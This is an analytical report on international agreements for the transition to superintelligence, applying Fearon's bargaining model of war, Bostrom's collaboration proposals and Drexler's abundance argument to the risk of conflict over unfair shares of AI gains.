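# International agreement on the transition to superintelligence, and the risk of conflict over unfair shares

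## Why a state might refuse a future that makes it richer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody can be sure when either will arrive. A transition to superintelligence could multiply the world's wealth, but it could also let the owners of the systems dominate everyone else. States that expected to lose from the transition would have a reason to stop it by sabotage or war, and this might hold even for states that it would make richer. This report is about what states would have to agree on so that none of them prefers to wreck the transition, and how far the fairness of each state's share, real or perceived, affects the risk of conflict.

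Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. Bostrom thought that a modest head start could grow into one. In his example, AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", where the system contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world together, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Such a lead is not unusual, since the gap between the leader and the runner-up ran from one month to five years in the six twentieth-century races Bostrom looked at, which included the fission bomb and the first human spaceflight.

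*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a disagreement among analysts over whether such a lead would overcome a nuclear arsenal. Some worry that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others expect spies to erode any lead. Who is right may not matter much for the risk of war, because a government that merely fears the lead already has a motive to act.

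Governments now treat all this as a practical matter. In June 2026 US President Donald Trump signed an order that encourages AI developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September he and China's Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains "SI" as another term for AI in general, so the term's use in an official statement is weak evidence that anyone is negotiating about superintelligence in the strict sense.

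### Who could wreck the transition, and how

The United States and China lead in AI and have the most ways to spoil each other's progress. Either could launch cyberattacks on the other's AI programme or bomb its data centres. They could also go to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Bostrom wrote that a powerful state might try to acquire a foreign project by means such as theft, kidnapping, bribery or conquest, and might destroy a project it could not acquire. He added that a country that sees itself losing a winner-takes-all race may try a desperate strike, and that the leader, expecting this, may strike first.

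Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race. Sabotage may not work. It is also hard to picture either one attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless from outside. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see the other's AI improving explosively. I take this to mean that the danger is concentrated in a short period near the end of the race, when there would also be least time to negotiate.

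The other nuclear powers, including Russia, France, Pakistan and North Korea, trail in AI but can threaten retaliation as long as they trust their arsenals to survive an attack. If that trust weakens, some might let machines make launch decisions so that a disarming strike could not prevent a response. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as the "dead hand", and Rendall and colleagues suggest the idea might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The transition could then lead to a nuclear war that no government had chosen.

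Most states have neither nuclear weapons nor frontier AI systems, so they have less leverage. They could host data centres for a country or company that wanted to escape an agreement, or side with one great power against the other. Some analysts fear that AI will help states and non-state groups invent new biological weapons. If it does, a government that could not do serious damage at the start of the transition might be able to halfway through.

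The companies that build the systems could break an agreement by training in secret or by selling what they had promised to withhold. Bostrom expected little bloodshed from a race between firms, but he thought it might be almost as bad as a race between states, because he expected most of the harm from competition to come from neglected precautions rather than from fighting. He thought governments would probably try to nationalise the companies, an option they don't have with each other.

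Public anger can also undo an agreement that a leader has signed. In the United States, political pressure already runs in opposite directions. VOA reports that Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to ban it. An American president who signed a treaty would have to defend it against both camps. But the public may lose its influence over leaders. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of its people, or even of its wider elite. Citizens who want a guarantee should therefore probably ask for it while leaders still need their support.

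### What a deal has to offer

An agreement can keep the peace only if every party able to wreck the transition expects to get more from the deal than from refusing it, even if refusal includes sabotage or war. Fearon's bargaining model of war gives this central condition a formal basis.

A state deciding whether to accept a deal compares it with what it expects to happen if it refuses, and its present position matters little. It might accept a deal that leaves it poorer than it is now if refusing means a war it would lose. It might also reject a deal that makes it ten times richer if it believes that a strike this year would save it from being dominated five years from now.

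What each party expects also matters, so a promise that nobody believes is worthless, however large. Bostrom gives the example of the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union so that it would protect both countries. Reagan may have been sincere, but Mikhail Gorbachev took the offer for a ruse, noting that the Americans would not even share their machinery for milking cows.

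A deal can keep the peace and still be unjust. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk that superintelligence goes catastrophically wrong, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. But she has no power to disrupt a deal, so one that left her out could still keep the peace.

### Three complaints that go by the name of unfairness

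A government that calls a division unfair may mean that the deal leaves it worse off than it is today, that it gains but falls behind a rival that gains more, or that it had no say in the terms, however generous they are. These complaints call for different remedies.

Suppose that a state has an income of 80 and its rival an income of 100. The rival builds superintelligence, and under the terms it announces, its own income rises to 1,000 and the other state's to 240. The poorer state is three times as rich as before, but its income is now 24% of its rival's, down from 80%. The rival then doubles the offer by handing over another 240. The poorer state now has 480 and the rival 760. That is six times the poorer state's original income, but at 63% of its rival's income, it is still further behind than when it had 80%. It also had no part in setting either offer, and the rival can stop paying.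 A seat on the body that decides the payments would give it a say, but would not by itself change either state's income.

Loss is the cheapest complaint to remedy if growth is as fast as some people predict. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings. They think that for a sufficiently rich state, it might hardly matter whether it gives away 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gives something. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

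That reasoning is much less persuasive to a state that minds falling behind. Bostrom and colleagues separate two ways in which the transition could upset the present order. In concentration, wealth and influence become more unequal. In permutation, states' current ranking no longer predicts their later one, so a great power could become a minor one. They do not claim that either is likely, only that extreme versions are more likely than in ordinary times. A government might mind falling behind for two reasons. It might care about rank for its own sake, or it might object because it expects a much richer rival to use that wealth to coerce it later, leaving it worse off. Security guarantees could resolve the fear of coercion but would do little for a government concerned with rank itself.

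A state may also refuse an offer because it would have no real say, even if it would have a vote. In the Baruch plan of 1946, the United States proposed to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons and put the technology under an international agency, with no veto for the great powers over the punishment of violators. According to Bostrom, Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Advanced AI adds a new difficulty. Bostrom and colleagues describe a possible "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If only one party had such a system, the other parties' signatures would no longer show that they had freely agreed.

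The main uncertainty is how much weight these complaints deserve. Bargaining theory suggests a very small guaranteed share can be enough to keep the peace, but people in experiments refuse far larger shares.

### Bostrom's case for collaboration

Bostrom made the original case for settling the division in advance. He worried about a "race dynamic", in which each project fears that another will overtake it and so cuts back on safety. Collaboration would reduce haste, allow more precautions, let projects share ideas on how to control the systems, and avoid violent conflict. He also thought it would spread the gains more widely, because a project's sponsors presumably want at least a fair share for themselves, and more sponsors would mean more people with a share. The larger the group, the less its members would have to give up to be generous to outsiders. If 90% of humanity already belonged,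 bringing everyone else up to the same level would take at most 10% of the members' holdings.

The connection with peace runs in the other direction as well. If everybody stands to benefit equally from any project's success, there is less reason to fight over who succeeds. And Bostrom thought self-interest would usually favour such a deal, because the prize is so large that people get most of what they want from a tiny part of it. Most people, he wrote, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. (Eric Drexler has since built a fuller argument on abundance.)

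Bostrom himself made serious qualifications to this argument. Many people care about rank, and no quantity of resources can put everyone at the top of the rich list. Wealth may also buy things in the future that it cannot buy now. A billionaire today does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but if minds ran on computers, a thousand times the computing power might give a thousand times the subjective lifespan. People's desire for more would then fade more slowly. I would add that Bostrom's example of the galaxies describes a choice for individuals, and it is not obvious that a general staff thinks about its share in the same way.

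As a first step he proposed a norm, the common good principle, that superintelligence should be built only to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. People and firms could adopt it voluntarily, and laws and treaties could follow. He suggested, for example, that states might agree that if any one of them exceeded a very high share of world output, say 90%, the excess would be distributed evenly. This would compensate other states only after they had fallen hopelessly behind, and a state with 89% of world output would still owe them nothing. The principle also leaves open who decides what benefits humanity, which would be the first concern of a state with no say in the decision.

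In comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on the book, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that the race had been described accurately. He argued that firms might invest in safety because customers reward it, and that a secretive international project makes less sense if building advanced AI turns out to be long, incremental work.

Timing is the harder problem for Bostrom's proposal. He wanted collaboration to begin early, because a country that doesn't know whether it will win has a selfish reason to promise to share, as insurance against losing. He conceded that a formal worldwide arrangement would be hard to set up before most governments took superintelligence seriously. By 2026 some governments do, but they can also see that the United States and China are ahead, and Trump says that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that,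 and believes he is winning, has little selfish reason to promise to share.

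## Bargaining theory: when a losing state prefers war

A leader who expects to win the race might still share the gains if the loser could otherwise make serious trouble. This raises the questions of how much the leader would have to share and why the loser would believe the offer. Political scientists usually approach such questions with a model that Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why states fight when both sides know that war is costly and could avoid those costs by agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce.

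### The deals both sides prefer to war

Suppose two states, A and B, want the same prize, which has size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs each side *c*, in the same units as the prize. (Fearon lets the two costs differ.) War is then worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. A would rather have any share above *p* − *c* than fight, and B would rather let A have any share below *p* + *c* than fight. The shares between these two limits make up the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a range exists whenever war costs anything.

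Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war shifts with military strength. If the odds are even and war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize, A's share must be between 0.4 and 0.6. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.95, A can take the whole prize and B still won't fight, because war is worth −0.05 to B. Bargaining theory therefore suggests that a state will accept a very small share, or none, rather than fight a war it would lose.

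The model measures the costs of war relative to what is at stake. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, *c* is large even when the fighting would do little damage. A prize as large as superintelligence could make *c* small and the bargaining range narrow, unless the war would destroy the prize too.

The result needs only a few assumptions. The prize has to be divisible, and there has to be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Leaders also can't prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had this preference, with Hitler as a possible exception. If leaders dislike risk, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is wider.

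### Why states fight anyway

If a deal that both sides prefer to war nearly always exists, explaining war means explaining why they fail to reach it. Fearon finds three reasons that rational leaders could fail: private information that states have reasons to misstate, goods that can't be divided, and promises that nobody can enforce.

Private information can hide the range of splits that both sides would prefer to war. If both players in the $100 example are sure they would win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split satisfies both. Two rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but each gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength or willingness to fight, so neither has much reason to believe the other. A state may then fight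 partly to prove how strong it is.

AI probably makes this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current measures of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems. The rival could not easily prove the break-in, since proof would show the victim what to repair.

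In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are guessing at each other's progress, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Even if Kreps is right about ambiguity, her remedy depends on transparency, and a state that gains by misstating its progress has little reason to be transparent.

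Fearon finds indivisible goods the least convincing explanation for war. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. A throne can't be divided, but states can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

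A decisive strategic advantage seems indivisible, since two states can't both dominate the world. They could still divide the wealth it produced, or draw lots for who gets to lead. But the winner of the draw might refuse to pay the loser, or the loser might reject the result. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems, and that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. That seems right for superintelligence, where the hard part is making the leader keep to a division once it has the power to ignore it.

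Commitment problems arise when both sides know that a state would later have a reason to break a deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly does not solve this, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other even once is killed.

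States are in the gunslingers' position if striking first greatly improves their chance of winning. Suppose that war costs each side 10% of the prize's value, and that A wins 65% of the time if it attacks first but only 35% if B does. Each side then needs more than 55% of the prize to refrain from attacking, and no division gives both that much. In general, peace breaks down when the gap between A's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if B does is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

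Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often cause wars. Even in July 1914, leaders who held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first did not conclude that somebody would always want to attack, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages matter mostly because they narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. An AI system that could disable a rival's forces by surprise would create such an advantage. A system that merely made attacks cheaper would be less dangerous in this respect, because it would narrow the range without creating a commitment problem.

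The commitment problem behind preventive war is the one that superintelligence worsens most. A state that expects to be much weaker soon might accept a generous settlement today, but its rival can't credibly promise to remain generous once the balance of power has changed. Germany faced this problem in 1914, when its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but German leaders could expect a stronger Russia to push harder. Fearon stresses that a declining state may choose war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack and neither side is greedy or misinformed.

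### The price of a declining state's patience

A worked example shows how large the problem can be. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in every period, and all later periods together count 10 times as much as the present one. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize in every period from then on. The rising state has a 0.5 chance of winning today but a 0.95 chance from the next period onwards, because it is about to build a much more capable AI system. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period.

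If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in each period. The present counts for 1 and the future for 10, so war is worth 0.4 × 11 = 4.4.

If the declining state stays at peace without guarantees, the most the rising state can give it is the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the declining state would lose more than it gained by fighting, so the rising state can keep everything without provoking a war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, and a calculating government would fight now because war is worth more than that.

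In Fearon's general condition, the declining state prefers war when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the weight of the next period relative to the present one (10/11 in the example), and *c* is the total cost of war to the declining state (1.1). The left side is about 0.36 and the right side about 0.009, so the condition holds easily. The declining state would prefer war even if the rising state's chance of winning rose to just above 0.56, which is far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

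Now suppose that the two states split today's prize equally and sign a treaty dividing the later ones. The declining state gets 0.5 today and needs another 3.9 to match what it expects from war. Since the later periods have a total weight of 10, the treaty must guarantee it at least 39% of every later prize. At the moment of signing, the rising state should gladly accept a 39% guarantee, because it expects 0.5 + 6.1 = 6.6 under the treaty and 4.4 from a war today.

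The treaty is hard to guarantee. The rising state has promised to accept 61% of the prize in the next period, but by then it could expect 85%, after costs, by fighting. It could even keep the whole prize by refusing to hand over the rest, since the declining state would no longer gain by going to war over its share. Both governments can foresee this, so the declining state rejects a treaty that would make both of them better off, unless something other than the rising state's goodwill can enforce it.

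The guaranteed share needed to prevent war depends heavily on how much each side would lose by fighting. If each side's losses from war were 0.2 a period, the declining state would need 28% of later prizes. At 0.3 it would need 17%, and at 0.4 only 6%. The required share therefore ranges from very small when war would ruin both sides to large when an attack seems likely to bring few losses. Growth in the prize would not lower these figures by itself, because the winner of a war would get the larger prize too. It would help if states valued each addition to their wealth less than the last.

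A rising state could offer a guarantee by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon notes that it may have a reason to do so, because this can save it from being attacked. In the classical balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. For AI, the equivalent would be to give the rival some of the chips or models that the new power depends on, rather than an income that the leader can cut off. This would make the shift in power smaller. Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that AGI might help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments. But the declining state needs its guarantee before power shifts, and AGI may come too late if it arrives together with the shift.

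### Would anyone actually attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the pursuit of AGI could lead to war. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, sets out variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applies them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

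Fearon's model helps explain the second finding, because a monopolist whose rival is about to catch up is also a declining state, and it is declining from a very strong position. If the numbers in the example are reversed, the monopolist's chance of winning is 0.95 today and 0.5 from the next period on. War now is then worth 0.85 × 11 = 9.35 to it. Even if it keeps all of today's prize, it needs a guarantee of 83.5% of every later one to stay at peace. On the same terms, the laggard in the original example would have needed 34%. The monopolist can also use its AGI in the attack. An agreement that only reassures the countries that are behind would therefore miss part of the risk, because the leader may need reassurance about what happens when it is no longer the leader.

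These conclusions depend heavily on what leaders believe. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND researchers think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, with rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. In the worked example, explosive growth gives later prizes more weight, and a decisive military advantage is the jump from 0.5 to 0.95. If the change is slow, the declining state has time to respond, and if the lead is temporary, it can wait for its chances to recover.

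Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, likewise argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect from AGI than on how soon it will actually arrive. Those expectations may differ between countries. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that large language models will scale to superintelligence. Mueller adds that China's leaders might be content to follow closely and copy American advances, expecting to put them to better use. In that case, attacking American AI projects would damage their own source of ideas.

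Import AI points out that if war becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, informing them about it could be dangerous. Keeping quiet seems a poor solution, though. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to attack, but it also has no reason to negotiate guarantees, and it may change its mind too late to get any.

A losing state's decision also depends on whether an attack would work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to deter bids for AI dominance by the threat of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough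 to start a war over, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. In the model's terms, an attack that leaves the rival's programme running has a low chance of winning the prize. This is a good reason to think that Burdette and Demelash are right about the absolute odds. It is less reassuring about small, deniable acts of sabotage, which a government might try without much confidence of success because it has little to lose by trying.

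### Wrestling matches and auctions of risk

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon wrote about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI is unlikely to end the great powers' vulnerability to nuclear retaliation, so a rival's progress does not justify panic, an all-out arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

Before nuclear weapons, he writes, conflicts between great powers were like wrestling matches, which the larger, stronger or more skilful side tends to win. Nuclear weapons turned the most intense conflicts into auctions. A state with a secure second strike can destroy its enemy's cities even if it is losing on the battlefield, so neither side can win by strength alone. Each side "bids" by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or by using a few weapons. The bidding ends when one side decides that the issue isn't worth it, so the weaker side can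 win if it cares more about the issue.

Fearon uses North Korea as an example. It has less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of the population of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. If size alone decided conflicts, it would be helpless without a powerful ally. But Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him, and he has nuclear weapons, so he is fairly safe from invasion.

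AGI would undo nuclear deterrence only if it made it possible to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, or to stop nearly every weapon from arriving. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Missile defence faces similar problems, and it would not stop a bomb delivered by other means.

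The defender also has time to respond. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, keep submarines in lakes such as Baikal that enemy hunters can't reach, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory. Russia's concern about American missile defences has already contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon concedes only that something like mind control would defeat all of these measures.

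If he is right, the jump from 0.5 to 0.95 in the worked example does not happen between nuclear powers, at least where vital interests are concerned. The cost of war is also far higher than 0.1. He also argues in his 1995 article that the declining state would not need to attack now if it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in. A second-strike capability does not quite commit a state to fight, but it preserves the state's ability to do so. A nuclear power that falls behind in AI can therefore wait to see how the race turns out.

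The argument is much less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons. The outcome of their wars still depends on relative military strength, which AI could change very quickly. Fearon accepts that AGI could make armies better at taking territory from non-nuclear opponents, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground, but this is reassuring only if both sides have AGI.

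A non-nuclear state can seek protection from a nuclear ally or try to get nuclear weapons of its own. Fearon thinks AGI might start to make nuclear capabilities easier to acquire, and a frightened government would have a strong motive to try. If a state does neither, the bargaining model predicts that it will accept almost any terms, since war offers it nothing. Most of the world's countries are in this position. What they receive from the transition would then depend on the leading powers' generosity or on competition between those powers, and little on the need to avoid war.

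Rendall and colleagues don't think Fearon's argument settles the matter. They reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also question whether humans can judge what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent, since we might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

The point about fear is the stronger of the two, and Fearon largely accepts it. He thinks a planned nuclear attack out of the blue is unlikely, but that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more realistic danger. The gorilla analogy is harder to use. Fearon had already considered a system that can do anything the laws of physics allow, and he objected that no sensible policy follows from it. He argued that if such a system were possible, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to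 build it would make no sense, since no government could be trusted with that much power. Our ignorance is a reason not to be very confident in any forecast, including Fearon's, but it doesn't give military planners a reason to think that a particular attack on a nuclear-armed rival would be a good idea.

Fearon's earlier work raises a more serious difficulty. In 1995 he used the Gulf War to show that a state may fight even if it has no fear of invasion. Iraq was not going to conquer the United States, but it could have used control of much of the region's oil as leverage, and the war was meant to prevent that. A nuclear power that fell far behind in AI might be in a similar position. Its cities and government would be safe, but it could expect to lose markets, allies and influence year after year. Fearon answers in his 2025 chapter that states can respond to coercion by raising the risk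 of nuclear war when an issue is important enough to them. But many losses would not be that important, and nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over each of them. Nuclear weapons may therefore protect a losing state's survival but do much less to protect its income and rank, which leaves it with a motive for sabotage short of war.

### What the models leave out

Fearon's 1995 model treats each state as a single rational person, though he does not think real states are always like this. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon leaves such mechanisms out of the model, but he considers them very important in practice. The omission matters a great deal for AI. A country that owns 60% of the gains might pass them on to a few companies, and a leader who expects to lose office, or his life, if his country falls behind may prefer a gamble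 that is terrible for everybody else.

The model also can't predict when a war will break out. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Commitment problems between the United States and China could thus persist for years without a war, or could suddenly lead to one. The numbers in the worked example are also uncertain, because nobody knows what chance the declining state would have in a war fought today or what the war would cost. Changing either figure can reduce the necessary share from 39% to almost nothing.

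Fairness plays no part in Fearon's model. The 39% is the share that makes peace as good as war for the declining state, and if that state had a weaker army, its government would accept less. Leaving fairness out could make peace look either easier or harder to reach than it is. A public that felt cheated might refuse a share that was much better than war, so peace would require a larger share than the model suggests. On the other hand, a rising state whose citizens thought they owed the other side its 39% might actually hand it over, which would make the guarantee easier to believe. The model rules out both possibilities because every state in it keeps a promise only as long as doing so serves its interests, and accepts any offer better than war, however much the other side keeps.

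## The argument that abundance makes shares matter less

In the bargaining examples so far, the prize stayed the same size, so one state's gain was always the other's loss. AI could make the prize much larger. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks this would remove much of the reason to fight over it. In a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked how rivals would behave if they expected humanity's resources to grow a thousandfold. He returned to the question in a 2024 essay with the same title. The name comes from "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A "Paretotopia" is a future that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

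### What a party gains by grabbing

Suppose that A and B each hold 0.5 of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50% and A takes 90% of it, B has only 0.15. The world is richer, but B has lost most of what it had and has a strong reason to fight. If the total instead grows to 1,000 and A takes 90%, B has 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

A also has less reason to be greedy. Drexler assumes that every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it, so value rises with the logarithm of resources. He argues from graphs, and the numbers here are added as an illustration. If A takes half of the 1,000 units, its resources rise from 0.5 to 500, and their value to A rises by ln 1,000 = 6.91. If A takes 90%, its resources rise to 900, and their value rises by ln 1,800 = 7.50. The extra 400 units add only 0.59.

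A grab can also fail. If failure would leave A with what it has today, grabbing is worthwhile only if 7.50 times the chance of success is more than 6.91, which means the chance of failure has to be below about 8%. If failure would destroy nine-tenths of what A has today, the limit falls to 6%. If it would destroy everything, no risk of failure is worth taking, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

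The limit depends on how much growth the parties expect:

| Growth in total resources | A's gain from half | A's gain from 90% | Highest chance of failure at which grabbing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.82 | 14.40 | 4% |

Drexler says in the talk that trying to take everything is a losing choice for a party that allows for risk. That is true only if the attempt is likely enough to fail. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might put the chance of failure at 1%, and would then do better by trying to take everything. The argument is strongest for rivals who can still do each other serious harm.

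It also gives some reason to expect a fairly equal division between such rivals. Suppose A demands 90% and B insists on half. If B gives in, it gets 100 units, a gain of 5.30, and if it holds out successfully, it gains 6.91. B should therefore hold out as long as the chance of wrecking the whole transition is below 23%, while A should do so only if the chance is below 8%. B could outbid A in one of Fearon's auctions of risk. Drexler similarly concludes, without the calculation, that each party does best to aim for an outcome that looks reasonably fair to the others. But if B can't wreck the transition, A risks nothing by taking 90%, and B can only hope that A doesn't consider the extra gain of 0.59 worth taking.

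### Judging from today's position

In every row of the table, 90% is worth 0.59 more to A than half. Growth leaves that gain unchanged and only makes it small compared with what A would lose by failing.

Drexler acknowledges in his 2024 essay that logarithms don't fully capture his point. On a logarithmic scale, going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth exactly as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, but he thinks most people who live on $100,000 would be far keener on the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone judges it. His argument therefore requires decision-makers to in effect make a single choice, from today's position, about a future with vastly more total resources.

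This condition is hard to meet. If the thousandfold growth comes in three tenfold steps and the parties bargain again before each one, the second row of the table applies every time, and grabbing is worthwhile at up to a 20% risk of failure. The parties will also have become used to being rich by the third round.

The consequences of failure matter just as much, because abundance discourages a fight only if the fight puts that abundance at risk. Suppose that a failed grab by A lets B take 90% of the enlarged total, leaving A with 10%. Grabbing is then worthwhile for A as long as the chance of failure is below 27%, whether resources have grown tenfold or a millionfold.

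### What becomes of the 39%

How much abundance helps avert preventive war depends on the same condition. In the earlier example, a declining state needed to be guaranteed 39% of every later prize to stay at peace. Suppose that peace multiplies every later prize by 1,000 and war does not. The declining state still needs 3.9 from later prizes on top of half of today's, but the total weight of later prizes has risen from 10 to 10,000, so the guaranteed share it needs falls to 0.039%. This calculation does not need logarithms.

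The argument counts only material gains, though. A state with 0.04% of the later prizes gets 0.39 in each period, which is less than its half of today's prize, while its rival gets more than 999. A government would accept being about 2,500 times poorer than its rival only if it cared very little about its relative position.

The figure also depends on war forfeiting all of the growth. If the winner of a war would still get the thousandfold prize, and the costs of war rose in proportion, the declining state would need about 40%, much as before. Even a 10% chance that the winner would get the growth raises the necessary share from 0.04% to 4%. A nuclear war might well end the growth for everybody. A cyberattack that set back a rival's AI programme by two years would probably only postpone it, and the attacker might hope to reach superintelligence first. Tiny shares therefore seem enough to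 prevent a mutually destructive war but not to prevent sabotage.

A promise of 0.04% also has to be believable. The leader would gain very little by breaking it, so a mild preference for keeping its word might be enough. Billionaires' giving provides some evidence of how generous people become when they have far more than they can consume. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. The essay treats this as a weak sign that vast wealth would not make people much more altruistic. But 6% is 150 times the 0.04% in the example. Giving at that rate could cover the smallest guarantee, though it would fall far short of 39%, and billionaires don't usually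 give to their rivals.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

AI could make houses, medicine and energy cheap, but it cannot make everybody the leader. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976 for things like leadership positions. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) interprets the term as meaning scarce goods whose supply can barely grow, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some are physically limited, such as beautiful landscapes and paintings by Old Masters. Others are socially limited, such as status symbols, which lose their point when everyone has one, and undiscovered tourist destinations, which stop being undiscovered when tourists arrive.

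Growth does not help people get positional goods, because their rivals have grown richer too. A party's share of resources therefore matters as much for these goods as it ever did. Two buyers with 500 units each can compete for the same stretch of coast on equal terms. If one has 900 and the other 100, the richer buyer can win every auction, even though the poorer one is 200 times better off than before.

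Tyssedal adds that this kind of competition is not strictly zero-sum, because the supply of many such goods can grow a little, but that it is often wasteful. For example, when more people want the same leadership jobs, all of them spend longer in education to get one. States could similarly waste a good part of their new wealth trying to outrank each other.

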